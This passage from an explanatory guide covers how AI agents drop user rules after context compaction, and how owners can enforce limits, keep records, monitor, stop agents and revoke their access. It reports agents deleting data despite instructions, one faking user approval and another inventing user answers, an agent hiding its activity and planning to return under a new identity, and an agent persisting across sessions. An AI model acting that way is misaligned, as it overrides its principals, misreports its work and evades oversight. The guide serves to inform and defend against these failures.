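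A system-level rule also applies to every task. "Never delete email" is fine as a permanent rule for some people, but "don't touch the orders table" would get in the way the next time the owner wants an order corrected. The agent can also break a rule in the system message, because the rule is only text. PocketOS's agent had safety rules in its instructions and deleted the database anyway.

**Restating the rules** after each compaction works for temporary rules. Chen tested a harness that keeps rules in a protected block and inserts them word for word after every compaction. In the main tests, this cut violations to 0% for all seven models. The block took about 47 tokens, and the agents still carried out 99% of the actions the rules allowed.

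Wang and colleagues automated the collection of rules. A small model reads each user message, picks out instructions meant to last, and adds them to a list that the harness attaches to every summary. The model caught 90–95% of the rules, and the agent picked the compliant answer in 93–96% of test questions, up from about 54%. The model most often missed rules about actions (about 12% of them), which unfortunately include "wait for my go-ahead".

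Restating a rule doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. In the inbox experiment, repeating "don't act until I tell you to" right after compaction reduced the sessions with deletions from 30 to 13 out of 100. In one of those 13, the agent itself wrote something resembling the user's approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time. The result is worse than Chen's 0%, perhaps because Chen's agents made a single decision soon after the reminder, whereas these agents kept working through the inbox and had many chances to break the rule.

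Most users can't modify their harness, but they can paste their rules back in after each compaction. Wording also helps a little. In one of Wang's setups, calling a rule "an important constraint" raised its survival rate from 24.4% to 38.3%. Saying that the rule applied for the rest of the session raised the rate to 36.3%, and doing both was no better than doing one. Repeating a rule in several messages also helped, with most of the gain coming from the first ten repetitions. On chat transcripts, even a summarizer prompt designed to preserve rules kept less than 40% of them.

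**Shorter tasks** avoid the problem if they finish before compaction starts. Wang's inbox held 460 emails totaling about 157,000 tokens, and compaction began at 100,000. The emails in a batch of 100 would average about 34,000 tokens. The owner would open a new session for each batch and restate the rules at the start.

This is different from making the harness compact earlier. Shorter histories produce more faithful summaries. With one model, halving the history from 100,000 to 50,000 tokens raised the survival rate of rules stated at the start from 36% to 59%. But compacting at half the length means compacting more often, and each round can lose the rule. In Chen's tests, violations rose from 0% with no compaction to 78% after four rounds.

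Working in batches suits an inbox because the agent can judge each email mostly without reference to the others. It works much less well for finding out why a site is down, since the agent may need to connect something it saw in the first hour with something it finds in the third. For such a task, the owner could have the agent write its findings to a file and start each new session with that file and the rules.

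### Written rules and enforced limits

A written rule works only if it is in the model's context and the model follows it. A limit enforced by the credential, the harness or the service still applies when the rule has been dropped from the context. In Wang's inbox experiment, the delete tool ran without separate approval, so the user's written instruction was the only thing protecting the emails.

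Ying and colleagues included 600 runs in which the agent had no means of carrying out the forbidden action. There were no violations, even in the 300 runs where the rules were missing. That is true almost by definition, because the study counted only actions that took effect. It is also why enforced limits are preferable, since the outcome doesn't depend on how good the summary is.

For a job like Yue's, the user could give the agent permission to read mail but not delete it. The agent could still list its suggestions, and losing the instruction to wait would do little damage. Once the user had checked the list, a second session with permission to delete could move those messages to the trash. This adds a step, and the second session could still delete the wrong message, but the user would already have seen the list and could recover the message while it was still in the trash.

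Many of the shop owner's rules have an enforced version:

| Written rule | Enforced limit | What the limit doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't delete any orders" | A database account that can't delete | Overwriting an order with wrong details, if the account can edit |
| "Stay out of the live system" | No live credentials where the agent runs | Changes that deploy automatically once merged |
| "Show me emails before you send them" | A harness setting that holds every message for approval | An owner who approves without reading |
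| "Don't spend more than $50" | A card with a $50 limit | A bad purchase for $49 |
| "Explain each change before you make it" | None | Everything, so the owner has to restate the rule |

The last row is typical of instructions about how to work, which summaries lose more than a third of the time. No permission setting can enforce "keep the changes small" or "stop if you're unsure". Enforced limits need the same upkeep as narrow credentials, so it makes sense to enforce the rules whose violation would cause expensive or permanent damage and keep restating the others.

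A limit works better if its error message states the rule. When the database refuses a deletion with only "permission denied", an agent that no longer has the rule in its context may treat the refusal as a fault and look for another way to delete the data. A message such as "The owner has forbidden deletions in this table; ask before continuing" puts the rule back into the context.

### A check to run after compaction

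An owner can find out whether the rules are still in the agent's context by asking the agent what they are. The question mustn't state the rules, because the agent could then repeat them from the question.

1. Before the task starts, save the rules as a short numbered list outside the conversation.
2. When the product reports a compaction, pause the agent. Codex displays a warning at that point. If a product gives no notice, run the check at regular intervals during a long task.
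3. Ask: "Without using any tools, list everything I've told you not to do and everything that needs my approval. Then tell me what you plan to do next."
4. Compare the answer with the saved list. Look for weakened rules as well as missing ones, such as "be careful with the orders table" in place of "don't touch it".
5. Compare the plan with the original request. In the inbox experiment, "suggest" had turned into "delete", which would have shown up here.
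6. Paste in the full list, even if the answer was correct, so that the exact wording is in the context again.
7. If a rule was missing, check what the agent has done since the compaction before letting it continue.

The ban on tools matters because an agent could otherwise find the rules by searching its old transcript and answer correctly, even if it didn't have them while it was working. A correct answer shows that the rules are in the context, but the agent may still break them, as it did in 2 of the 25 inbox sessions where the summary preserved the instruction.

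The check also requires someone to be present. An agent working overnight may compact its context several times before anyone can question it, and Yue was away from her computer when the deletions began. For unattended work, the owner should assume that the agent will lose every rule stated only in the conversation, and give it only the permissions that would be acceptable without those rules.

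## What the agent remembers between sessions, and what the user stops knowing

A new session starts without the previous conversation, so an owner who pastes the rules back in after each compaction also has to paste them into each new session. Most agent products therefore offer stored memory, which is information the agent keeps outside the context window and reads back in later sessions. The model receives this memory as text in the prompt, along with the owner's request.

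### Four forms of stored memory

A project instruction file is a text file in the project's folder, such as AGENTS.md for Codex or CLAUDE.md for Claude Code. The harness adds it to the prompt when a session starts. Automatic notes are short statements that the agent saves while it works, such as "the tests need a running database". Saved conversations are transcripts of past sessions. A searchable index holds pieces of the user's code or mail, and the harness adds only the pieces that match the current request to the prompt.

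| Form | Who writes it | Who can read it | How long it lasts | How to inspect and delete it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project instruction file | The user or team, and often the agent | Anyone with access to the folder or repository | Until someone changes it, though git keeps old versions | Open it in a text editor |
| Automatic notes | The agent | The user, and the vendor if its servers hold them | Usually until the user deletes them or the agent replaces them | Use the memory page in the settings, or open the notes folder |
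| Saved conversations | The harness | The user, and the vendor if its servers hold them | As long as the product's retention rules allow | Use the history list, or find the transcript files on disk |
| Searchable index | An indexing program | The agent, and whoever hosts the index | Until someone deletes or rebuilds it | Look for a separate setting, since few products show the contents |

The owner may need to delete each form separately. Deleting a conversation can leave behind a note that the agent made from it, and disconnecting an account can leave behind an index of its contents. The latter happened to the tester whose assistant summarized her mail after she had disconnected it. Asking the agent in a new session what it has stored is a useful check, but an answer of "nothing" doesn't prove that the data is gone.

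Tirmazi and colleagues explain that agents work from the compacted context, so an agent can propose reversing a decision even though the reason for it is saved in a transcript on the owner's disk.

### What memory prevents and what it carries forward

Suppose the shop's oldest orders have numbers in a different format. Without a two-line note about this, the agent may "correct" the numbers every time it cleans up the database, and the owner has to explain the format again in every session.

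The same mechanism can preserve things the owner doesn't want kept. If the owner pastes a cloud key into the chat during an outage, the key goes into the transcript and perhaps into a note. If the agent writes it into an instruction file and commits that file, everyone with a copy of the repository has the key. Deleting the line doesn't remove the key from those copies or from git's history, so the owner has to revoke it.

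A note can also be correct when the agent writes it but become dangerous later. Say the agent notes in April that "shop-db-2" is the test database and safe to reset. In July the owner moves the live shop onto shop-db-2. If the agent relies on its note to reset the test database in October, it deletes the live shop's data. It would help to date the note and to tell the agent to check which site uses the database before resetting it, but a credential that can't reset the live database would help more.

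Some products keep one memory for the whole account. A shop owner who also manages a friend's shop from the same account may then find the wrong tax rate in the friend's invoices, or one shop's customer details in the other's files. Separate accounts or project-level memory reduce this risk, provided the owner checks that the product keeps the projects apart.

Memory can also carry a prompt injection into a later session, where the planted instruction looks like one of the agent's own notes. If the agent researches an error in a logged-out session and makes the repair in a separate session, the separation therefore protects the owner only if the two sessions share no memory. Notes written after browsing the open web should count as untrusted text, even when the session that reads them never opens a web page.

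Turning off automatic notes for web research is probably the simplest protection. For the main project, the owner can keep lasting facts in an instruction file under git and review each change as they would review code. The file still needs the rule checks described earlier, because a saved rule can drop out of the context window, or the agent may not follow it.

### When the reasons are in the agent's history

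As the agent's stored memory improves, the owner needs to remember less about how the project works. After a few months, the agent's transcripts may contain the only explanation of why the site uses a certain payment library or why one job runs at night. Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners understand agents mainly through what they can observe and review, such as outputs, changes and logs. But a list of changed lines rarely includes the alternatives the agent rejected.

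*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) defines an individual's cognitive debt as understanding a system too poorly to do a particular task. An owner with a lot of cognitive debt can't tell whether a proposed change is safe, and can't take over when the agent gets stuck. Switching to a competitor's agent is also harder, because notes and transcripts may not be as easy to move as a text file.

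### Do people understand code that an agent wrote?

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, the experiment closest to this situation, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web version of a game similar to tic-tac-toe. One group used an agent that edited their code directly. The other used a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write most of the code themselves. Nobody was told to expect questions about the code afterwards.

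The agent group finished faster and met more of the requirements, but scored much lower on comprehension. The difference was more than 0.8 standard deviations, which researchers conventionally call large. It varied a good deal by type of question:

| Question about the student's own code | Agent group | Chatbot group |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59.3% | 96.0% |
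| Which of these names and elements does it contain? | 70.1% | 79.3% |
| What is this part for? | 63.0% | 86.0% |
| What would happen if this part changed? | 74.1% | 75.0% |

Guessing would have scored 50% on the first question, so the agent group barely recognized their own code. But they predicted the effect of a change about as well as the chatbot group, and that skill matters more to an owner who has to approve changes. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the prediction questions may have been too easy.

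Both groups then had to add features using only the chatbot, and the agent group scored about as well as the other group. According to an exploratory analysis, this was because two effects nearly cancelled out. Starting with more complete code raised the agent group's scores by about 18 percentage points, but understanding that code less well lowered them by about 20.

Students who accepted the agent's edits file by file averaged 77.7% on comprehension, compared with 61.5% for those who let edits through by sending the next prompt. The file-by-file reviewers also tended to know more about web programming beforehand, so reviewing may not explain the whole gap. They still scored below the chatbot group's average. The study used students, two short tasks and GPT-4.1, which is now an old model.

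### Learning a new tool with an assistant

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study from Anthropic, tested learning instead of knowledge of one's own code. Fifty-two Python programmers had up to 35 minutes to do two tasks with Trio, a library for running several operations at once. None of them had used Trio before, and half had a chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

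The assisted group scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point scale, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.01). The paper reports this as 17%, although 4.15 is about 15% of 27. The gap was widest on debugging questions, perhaps because the unassisted group had run into more errors and fixed them. The assisted group wasn't significantly faster on average, but all 26 of its members finished both tasks, while four people in the other group didn't.

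Their scores differed widely with how they used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Had it write code, then asked how the code worked | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
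| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |

These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the more curious ones may have asked better questions and learned more. Still, asking for an explanation takes a few minutes and seems worth trying. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with agents, which require less thought from the user than a chat does, but they didn't test an agent.

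### Studies that found a small loss, no loss or a gain

The loss in Oertel and colleagues' experiment was smaller. Their 35 participants, who included students and professional developers, each wrote one short Java method alone and another with a chat assistant. The researchers then planted errors in both methods and in a third that the participant had never seen. Participants found 88.5% of the errors in the code they wrote themselves, 80% in the code they produced with the assistant and 66.9% in the unfamiliar code.

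The assistant also cut average programming time from 24 minutes 41 seconds to 14 minutes 31 seconds, and the later search for errors took only 30 seconds longer. That is worthwhile for a small method but may be less so for a whole system. The participants also searched for errors in the same session, while they could still remember some of the code. Ten of them admitted to checking the generated code only superficially, and one called this "a problem for my future self".

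*Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025) found no significant change in comprehension (p = 0.59) when 15 graduate students used GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, to add features to an unfamiliar program, even though they completed more of the work. This is weak evidence that Copilot does no harm, because the sample is small and everyone worked without Copilot first. They already knew the program better when they started using Copilot, which could have hidden a loss of comprehension. Students with higher comprehension looked back at their newly written code 4.7 times as often as the others.

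AI can also help people finish work they otherwise would not. Anderson, Vaz Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT*, asked ten advanced students to repair user registration in a program of 35,000 lines. Three of the five with ChatGPT succeeded, as did one of the five without it, a difference that could easily be chance with so few participants. ChatGPT helped some students out of difficulties but created difficulties for others. Oertel and colleagues also cite an experiment with 21 people that found no major difference in comprehension, although participants who let the AI lead did badly once they had to work without it.

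Experience doesn't guarantee understanding either. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) scored ten experienced Copilot users separately on tests passed and on understanding. The study split each score at the median and found developers in all four combinations, including some who passed many tests but scored low on understanding.

Evidence over longer periods is mostly indirect. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest site, from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI-assisted practice were associated with slower skill growth among most users, but not among those on the rosters of two elite contests. The study is observational, so people whose progress was already slowing may have turned to AI more. In a controlled experiment with logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who asked for AI help did worse once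 it was removed, but they too chose when to ask.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why better evidence is scarce. Controlled studies can measure what people learn, but not at the scale of real use, and the larger datasets from deployed products don't show what anyone learned. The experiments above make it likely that someone who delegates the writing and skims the result will understand it less well. But none of them followed a person through months of work on one project, so they don't show how much less the shop owner would understand after half a year.

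### A project that only the agent can deploy

Suppose the shop's agent has released every update to the website since April. The owner types "release it", and the agent does the following:

1. It pauses the queue that processes orders.
2. It changes the structure of the database.
3. It puts the new code on the live site.
4. It restarts the queue and places a test order.

In June the agent found that changing the database while the queue was running charged some customers twice. It saved a note, "pause queue before database changes", but left the reason in that day's transcript.

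In October the agent's vendor has an outage on a day when the checkout page is broken. The owner has the corrected code and a hosting dashboard with a "Deploy" button, but doesn't know that on this site the button also applies any waiting database changes. The owner presses it while the queue is running, and as a result customers pay twice.

Four records would have let the owner, or somebody they hired that afternoon, make the release safely:

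| Record | What it should contain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decision log | The choice, its date and reason, and when to reconsider it | "12 June: pause the queue before database changes, or orders in progress are charged twice. Reconsider if we change payment provider." |
| Deployment guide | Every step in order, the expected result, and what to do if it doesn't appear | "Pause the queue. Wait until the dashboard shows 0 running jobs. If it doesn't within five minutes, stop." |
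| List of credentials | What each one opens, where it is stored, when it expires and who can replace it, but never the secret itself | "Hosting login: password manager. Codes go to the owner's phone." |
| Record of a manual release | Who did it without the agent, when, and where they got stuck | "3 September: 50 minutes. Stuck at the hosting login because the codes went to an old phone." |

The agent can draft the first three from its transcripts and the project's files while it is still available. The owner should ask it to cite the command, log entry or code change behind each step, since a note may be outdated or wrong. The finished records belong in the project's repository, with a second copy that the owner can open if the repository is unavailable. The owner can then use the agent's instruction file to direct it to follow the same guide, which makes the written steps less likely to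 differ from the real ones.

For the rehearsal, the owner closes the agent and makes a release to the staging site using only the records. Whenever they want to ask the agent something, the guide is missing a step or an explanation. After filling those gaps, they do the same on the live site with a harmless change, such as a spelling correction. They should repeat the exercise after any change to the hosting or payment system.

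Of these practices, the decision log comes closest to having been tested. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding assistant, Aporia, that asks the programmer yes-or-no design questions, keeps the answers in an editable list and writes tests for each one. In the paper's example, a website for reviewing conference papers, Aporia makes the programmer decide whether reviewers can see authors' names. An ordinary agent might settle that somewhere in a long plan, and the programmer might never notice that there was a choice.

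Fourteen programmers used both Aporia and an ordinary planning agent to add features to existing software. With Aporia, their understanding of the program matched the code more closely. The study doesn't show how much of this improvement came from the list rather than the questions and tests, or whether anyone could use the list months later. A log that the agent fills in and the owner never reads may help much less.

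Some indirect evidence supports rehearsals. Oertel and colleagues describe three earlier experiments, each with 172 people, in which participants who relied on an external aid did worse on a surprise memory test. Most of that loss disappeared when they knew the test was coming. An owner who knows they must make the October release by hand may therefore pay more attention to how the agent makes September's, although a laboratory memory test is very different from a website release.

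Recommending the deployment guide and the list of credentials is a judgment. A stranger probably could not make the release without them, but these studies did not measure how much they help after months of work with an agent. The rehearsal lets the owner test them directly on their own project. How much of this is worth doing depends on how much damage an outage would do. Balepur and colleagues accept that quick results may be enough for a personal project built for fun, and the owner of such a site could reasonably skip all four records. A shop that takes payments every day should at least have the guide and one successful manual release.

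## Watching, stopping, undoing and withdrawing access

A deployment guide lets the shop owner carry on without the agent, but first they have to find out that something has gone wrong, stop the agent, undo what it did and take back its access.

| Step | How it works | Time it needs | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | A person or program checks records of what the agent did | Seconds with an automatic alert, otherwise hours or weeks | A customer reports the damage first |
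| Stop | The owner interrupts the agent or cuts off its credential | Seconds, once the owner reaches the control | The service logs more actions after the stop |
| Undo | The owner restores an earlier version or a backup | Minutes to days | The recovery period is over, or the copy is incomplete |
| Withdraw | The owner ends each kind of access separately | Minutes for each connection | An old credential still works |

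### Three records of the same action

If some order records disappear overnight, the owner can check the database company's log, read the harness's transcript, or ask the agent.

| Record | What it contains | What it can miss | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service's log | Requests the service received, with times and credentials | The owner's instructions and what the agent had read | The service, and sometimes an account administrator |
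| The harness's transcript | Messages, tool calls and their results | What a script did after the agent started it | Anyone with access to the machine, possibly including the agent |
| The agent's account | An explanation written on request | Anything no longer in the context window | The agent writes a new one each time |

The service's log is the best record of what happened to the data. The transcript is more useful for finding the cause, because it may contain a web page with a planted instruction or a summary that left out a rule.

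An agent's report of what it did can be badly wrong. In a coding session described in *measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, an agent was supposed to interview the user about a design and record the answers for other agents to follow. The question tool was broken and returned empty answers to all 16 questions. The agent wrote down a dozen specific decisions anyway and attributed them to the user, who later asked where the answers had come from. Anyone who read the transcript would have seen the blank replies.

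At least one record of the agent's activity should be kept where the agent can't edit it. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute in which an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos model targeted the maintainer of a software project. When challenged, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The institute discovered the problem through unusual network traffic and found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

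Such attempts to hide evidence usually fail. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, catalogues 44 cases in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. No agent in those cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could catch them all. But a person or program has to check the logs. Anthropic took ten weeks to find the false police tip that its model had submitted in July.

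An owner who can't read logs every day can set up alerts for deletions, payments, new credentials and changes to permissions. The alerts should go to an inbox the agent can't access, so it can't delete them. Some agent products offer little help with this. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), 12 of 30 agents provided no usage monitoring or only notified users who had reached their usage limit.

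### Why a confession doesn't establish the cause

PocketOS's agent wrote its confession as a model writes any text, by producing a plausible continuation of what was in its context. It could use the tool calls and messages still there, but it had no record of the computation that led to the deletion. A question such as "Why did you ignore my rule?" also influences the answer, because it assumes that the agent had the rule and ignored it. If compaction had removed the rule from its context, the agent might still apologize for ignoring it.

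The explanation can still contain useful leads. If the agent says it found a token in a certain file, the owner can check the transcript for the command that opened the file. Reasoning the agent wrote before the deletion is better evidence than an apology afterwards, but it is also generated text and may not match what caused the action.

To test a suspected cause, a developer can rerun the agent in a sandbox from the same starting point with one thing changed. If the agent deletes the test records in most runs with the forum thread in its context and in none without it, the thread probably contributed. One run of each would be weak evidence, because the same model can act differently on the same text. Chen ran similar experiments, removing a rule from a summary and then putting it back.

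### Separating the agent's actions from the owner's

If the agent deletes the orders at 2:07 am using the owner's token, the service will log the deletion under the owner's name. Giving the agent its own account puts the agent's name in the log instead and lets the owner search for everything that account did.

Ibrahim and Li want the log to also identify the person who delegated the task and any agents in between. They think it's impractical to prevent all misuse in systems where agents can bring in new tools and other agents, so people need a record to work out afterwards who authorized what.

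Ganesan's proposed authenticator would create such a record outside the agent. Each time it signed or refused a request, it would log the agent, the person's mandate, the action, the target and the outcome. Each entry would be cryptographically linked to the one before, so later tampering would be detectable. An administrator could still switch the authenticator off, but that would leave a detectable gap. The authenticator wouldn't capture actions that need no credential, such as editing a local file, so the harness would have to report those.

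An ordinary separate account already provides much of the benefit, unless the agent finds the owner's key and uses that instead.

### What usage data shows about supervision

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people's supervision of Claude Code changed with experience. It measured interruptions per turn, where a turn is the work the agent does between receiving a user's message and stopping.

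| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which every action was approved automatically | About 20%, below 50 sessions | Over 40%, by 750 sessions |
| Turns the user interrupted | 5%, at around 10 sessions | About 9% |

Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop checking each step and watch for moments when the agent needs redirecting. This is plausible, but experienced users may also take on harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. People still using the product after 750 sessions may also have worked differently from the start.

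More interruptions don't necessarily mean that users catch more harmful actions. In Anthropic's sample, users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). Another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much, and some happened because users already had enough help. The data doesn't show how many harmful actions users missed or noticed too late.

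*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), the collection of coding sessions mentioned earlier, provides some independent evidence. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns and pushed back in 45.7% by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. They were therefore about ten times as likely to object after the agent had stopped as to interrupt it. Objecting afterwards is usually fine for undeployed code, but too late for an email the agent has already sent.

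The two sources seem to disagree about how often agents ask for help. Anthropic found that Claude Code paused for clarification more often than people interrupted it, while Baumann and colleagues found that agents in the SWE-chat data rarely stopped to ask. The two sources studied different users and may have counted questions differently, but they overlap because about 69% of the SWE-chat data comes from Claude Code. The developers in SWE-chat had all chosen to share their sessions, so they may not be typical.

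Anthropic's data covers only its own customers, and most of its findings on supervision come from software work, so the data can't show whether people supervise a banking assistant the same way. The company also used Claude to classify the reasons for interruptions, because privacy rules kept staff from reading the underlying sessions.

Anthropic reported in August that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point either turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Later figures are hard to compare with February's because review by a second model is now the default for many users, so a session without prompts no longer means that the user chose to remove them.

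### Stopping an agent in time

In Anthropic's February data, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so half of all turns could end before a user opened an alert. At the peak in January, about one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, which is plenty of time to intervene, but also long enough that the user might not be there to do it.

An agent can do a lot while its user is on the way back. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* cites roughly 17,600 autonomous actions over four and a half days in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face. That is one every 22 seconds on average, day and night. Suppose an alert takes 30 seconds to arrive, the owner looks at their phone four minutes later, and revoking the token takes another minute. At the same pace, the agent takes 15 more actions:

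330 seconds / 22 seconds per action = 15 actions

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends directly measuring, among other things, how long a person takes to acknowledge a problem, how long they take to gain competent control, and what the agent does in the meantime. Acknowledging an alert isn't enough if the owner then spends 20 minutes looking for the right page.

Summer Yue's orders from her phone didn't stop the agent that was deleting her email, and she had to run to the computer. A stop control therefore has to work from wherever the user is likely to be:

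| Control | Where the owner has to be | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Typing "stop" in the chat | Anywhere the chat works | Everything, if the message arrives late or the model doesn't follow it |
| Stop button | In the app, perhaps on one particular device | Scripts the agent has already started |
| Ending the agent's process | At the computer, or connected to it remotely | Separate scripts, and agents on other machines |
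| Revoking the credential | Anywhere the owner can log in to the service | Requests the service has accepted, and use of other credentials |

Typing "stop" adds text to the model's context, so it works only if the model follows the instruction. The other three controls don't depend on this, but the product may not have a good stop button. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found that users of 5 out of 30 agents, including 2 of the 5 browser agents, couldn't easily intervene before the agent finished.

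For an agent working in the cloud, revoking its credential is usually the best way to stop it remotely. The owner should save the page for doing this on their phone and make sure they can log in without the computer the agent is using. They can test this by leaving the building and trying to stop the agent while it adds a line to a harmless file every few seconds. The time of the last line shows how long the stop took.

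If a deletion takes nine seconds, a person who receives an alert can't react in time to stop it. Stopping it requires a check before the action or an automatic limit, such as a service that refuses more than five deletions an hour. Anthropic reports that its automated reviewer stopped an agent from ending processes in roughly 2,000 pods, groups of programs running on a shared computing system. The agent had also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress. A person reacting to an alert would have had little chance of preventing the damage, though this is the company's own example.

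Stopping the agent can also leave a job half done. If the shop's agent pauses the order queue to make a release and the owner stops the agent before it restarts the queue, new orders will pile up. Before leaving, the owner should check which step in the deployment guide the agent completed last.

### What the owner can undo

| Action | Can the owner reverse it? | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Committing a bad change to the code | Yes, with another commit | The old version in git's history |
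| Deleting data from a service with delayed deletion | Until the delay ends | Problems caused while the data was missing |
| Moving an email to the trash | Until the service empties the trash | A missed reply |
| Sending a message | Usually not | The recipient's copy and anything they did because of it |
| Disclosing a password or key | No, but the owner can replace it | Anything someone did with it before then |
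| Disclosing customers' details | No | Copies the owner can't find |

Reverting a commit restores the code but doesn't undo everything the code did. If the agent deployed a faulty checkout page, the owner can restore the old page in minutes but may still have to refund 40 customers.

Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million tool calls made by its customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, a task with 200 calls would include an average of 1.6 irreversible actions. But the rate is an average across very different jobs. An agent that answers customers' emails may take irreversible actions all day, while one that edits code in a sandbox may take none.

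### A deletion on a Friday evening

Suppose the shop's agent deletes last year's orders by mistake. The service keeps deleted data for 48 hours, as Railway now does.

| Time | What happens | Recovery time left |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, 6:00:00 pm | The agent requests the deletion | 48 hours |
| Friday, 6:00:09 pm | The orders disappear from the shop's system | Almost 48 hours |
| Saturday, 10:00 am | A customer asks for an old invoice and an employee can't find it | 32 hours |
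| Saturday, 10:20 am | The owner revokes the agent's credential | 31 hours 40 minutes |
| Saturday, 12:30 pm | The owner finds the deletion in the service's log | 29 hours 30 minutes |
| Saturday, 1:00 pm | The owner cancels the deletion and checks the restored orders | 29 hours |

The owner cuts off the agent before investigating, because the agent could otherwise delete the orders again or, with enough permissions, erase the recoverable copy. Undoing the deletion is safer than restoring the whole database from Friday's backup, which would erase the orders customers placed on Saturday.

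If the shop is closed at weekends, employees might not notice until 9 am on Monday. By then, 63 hours will have passed and the data will have been unrecoverable for 15 hours.

The longest time between checks, plus the time needed to find and cancel a deletion, has to be shorter than the recovery window. In this example, the window was 48 hours and the owner needed three hours after the first sign of trouble. A daily check would work (24 + 3 = 27 hours), but a check every two days could be too late (48 + 3 = 51 hours). If the owner checked only once a week and deletions were equally likely at any hour, they could cancel only those made in the 45 hours before the check, or about 27% of them (45/168).

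### Withdrawing access piece by piece

Closing the agent's app closes a program on the owner's device, but the credentials remain valid because the services that accept them don't know that the app has closed. An agent in its maker's cloud may even keep working. The owner has to end at least six things separately:

| What to end | Where to do it | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens and cloud keys | The issuing service's security settings | Any copy keeps working until it expires |
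| OAuth grants | Each service's list of connected apps | The agent's maker can keep using the connection |
| Browser sessions | Each website's "log out everywhere" setting | The session cookie can keep working |
| Scheduled tasks | The agent's settings, the computer's scheduler and any cloud automation | The task starts again at its next scheduled time |
| Copied secrets | The service that issued them, by replacing the secret | Someone can use a copy the owner never found |
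| Stored memory | The agent's settings for notes, history and indexes | A later session can read the data |

Copied data can remain after a user disconnects an account, as in the Instinct case. Michael and Roesner also found that reopening an old session could restore an agent's access.

The agent may also have created new access. Before revoking a cloud key, it is worth checking the service's log for any users, keys or scheduled jobs created with it, because these can keep working after the key is revoked. Similarly, a forwarding rule added to an email account can keep sending copies of messages elsewhere. If the agent is still doing damage, the owner should revoke the key first and check the log afterwards.

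Ending a session may not end the agent's work. In the Hugging Face intrusion, which grew out of a cybersecurity test, the agent saved its progress to public text-sharing and file-sharing sites so that it could continue from one short-lived session to the next.

Ganesan's design would automate part of withdrawing access. The authenticator would revoke an agent's credential when the agent's mandate expired, when the employer's login system ended the user's session, or when the chain of action records was broken. Revoking the credential wouldn't delete copies of data the agent had already saved.

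After withdrawing access, the owner should check that it worked. A revoked token should produce an error, a logged-out browser should show a login page, and the service's log should show no new entries from the agent's account over the next week or so. Any new entry means the owner has missed something.

### Why incident counts don't give a rate

METR's catalogue had 44 incidents by May 2026, according to Mint, and METR's own page gives the same total. METR includes cases in which an agent took steps clearly against the user's intention, but leaves out tests designed to provoke such behavior. The cases came from three kinds of sources:

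- 18 from METR's own capability tests, chosen as the most interesting from a quick review of cheating attempts
- 24 from public documents, of which 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post
- two that companies shared anonymously

Almost half the catalogue comes from Anthropic's reports, which may reflect how much Anthropic publishes more than how its models compare with others. METR also found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests but included only some of them. It can't rule out that companies missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

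The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, used a different method and counted 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. Its researchers searched more than 183,420 transcripts of AI conversations and commands that people posted on X, looking for behavior related to scheming, which roughly means an AI system covertly pursuing aims its user didn't intend. The two totals can't be added or compared because the inclusion rules differ and some cases may appear in both.

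Dividing 698 by 183,420 gives 0.38%, but that isn't the chance that an agent will misbehave in a session. People are more likely to post a transcript when something strange happens, and most sessions never appear on X. The rate of incidents per session would be

N / (d × U)

where N is the number of recorded incidents, d is the share of all incidents that someone records, and U is the total number of sessions. If d were 10%, the 698 incidents would mean about 7,000 in total. That would be one in about 143 sessions if there had been a million sessions, or one in about 143,000 if there had been a billion. Nobody has published d or U for all agents.

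The same problem affects trends. The Centre's monthly count rose 4.9-fold during its study. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, puts the number of incidents reported in July at over 300, nearly double June's. Agents may be misbehaving more often, but more people may also be using them or posting about their failures.

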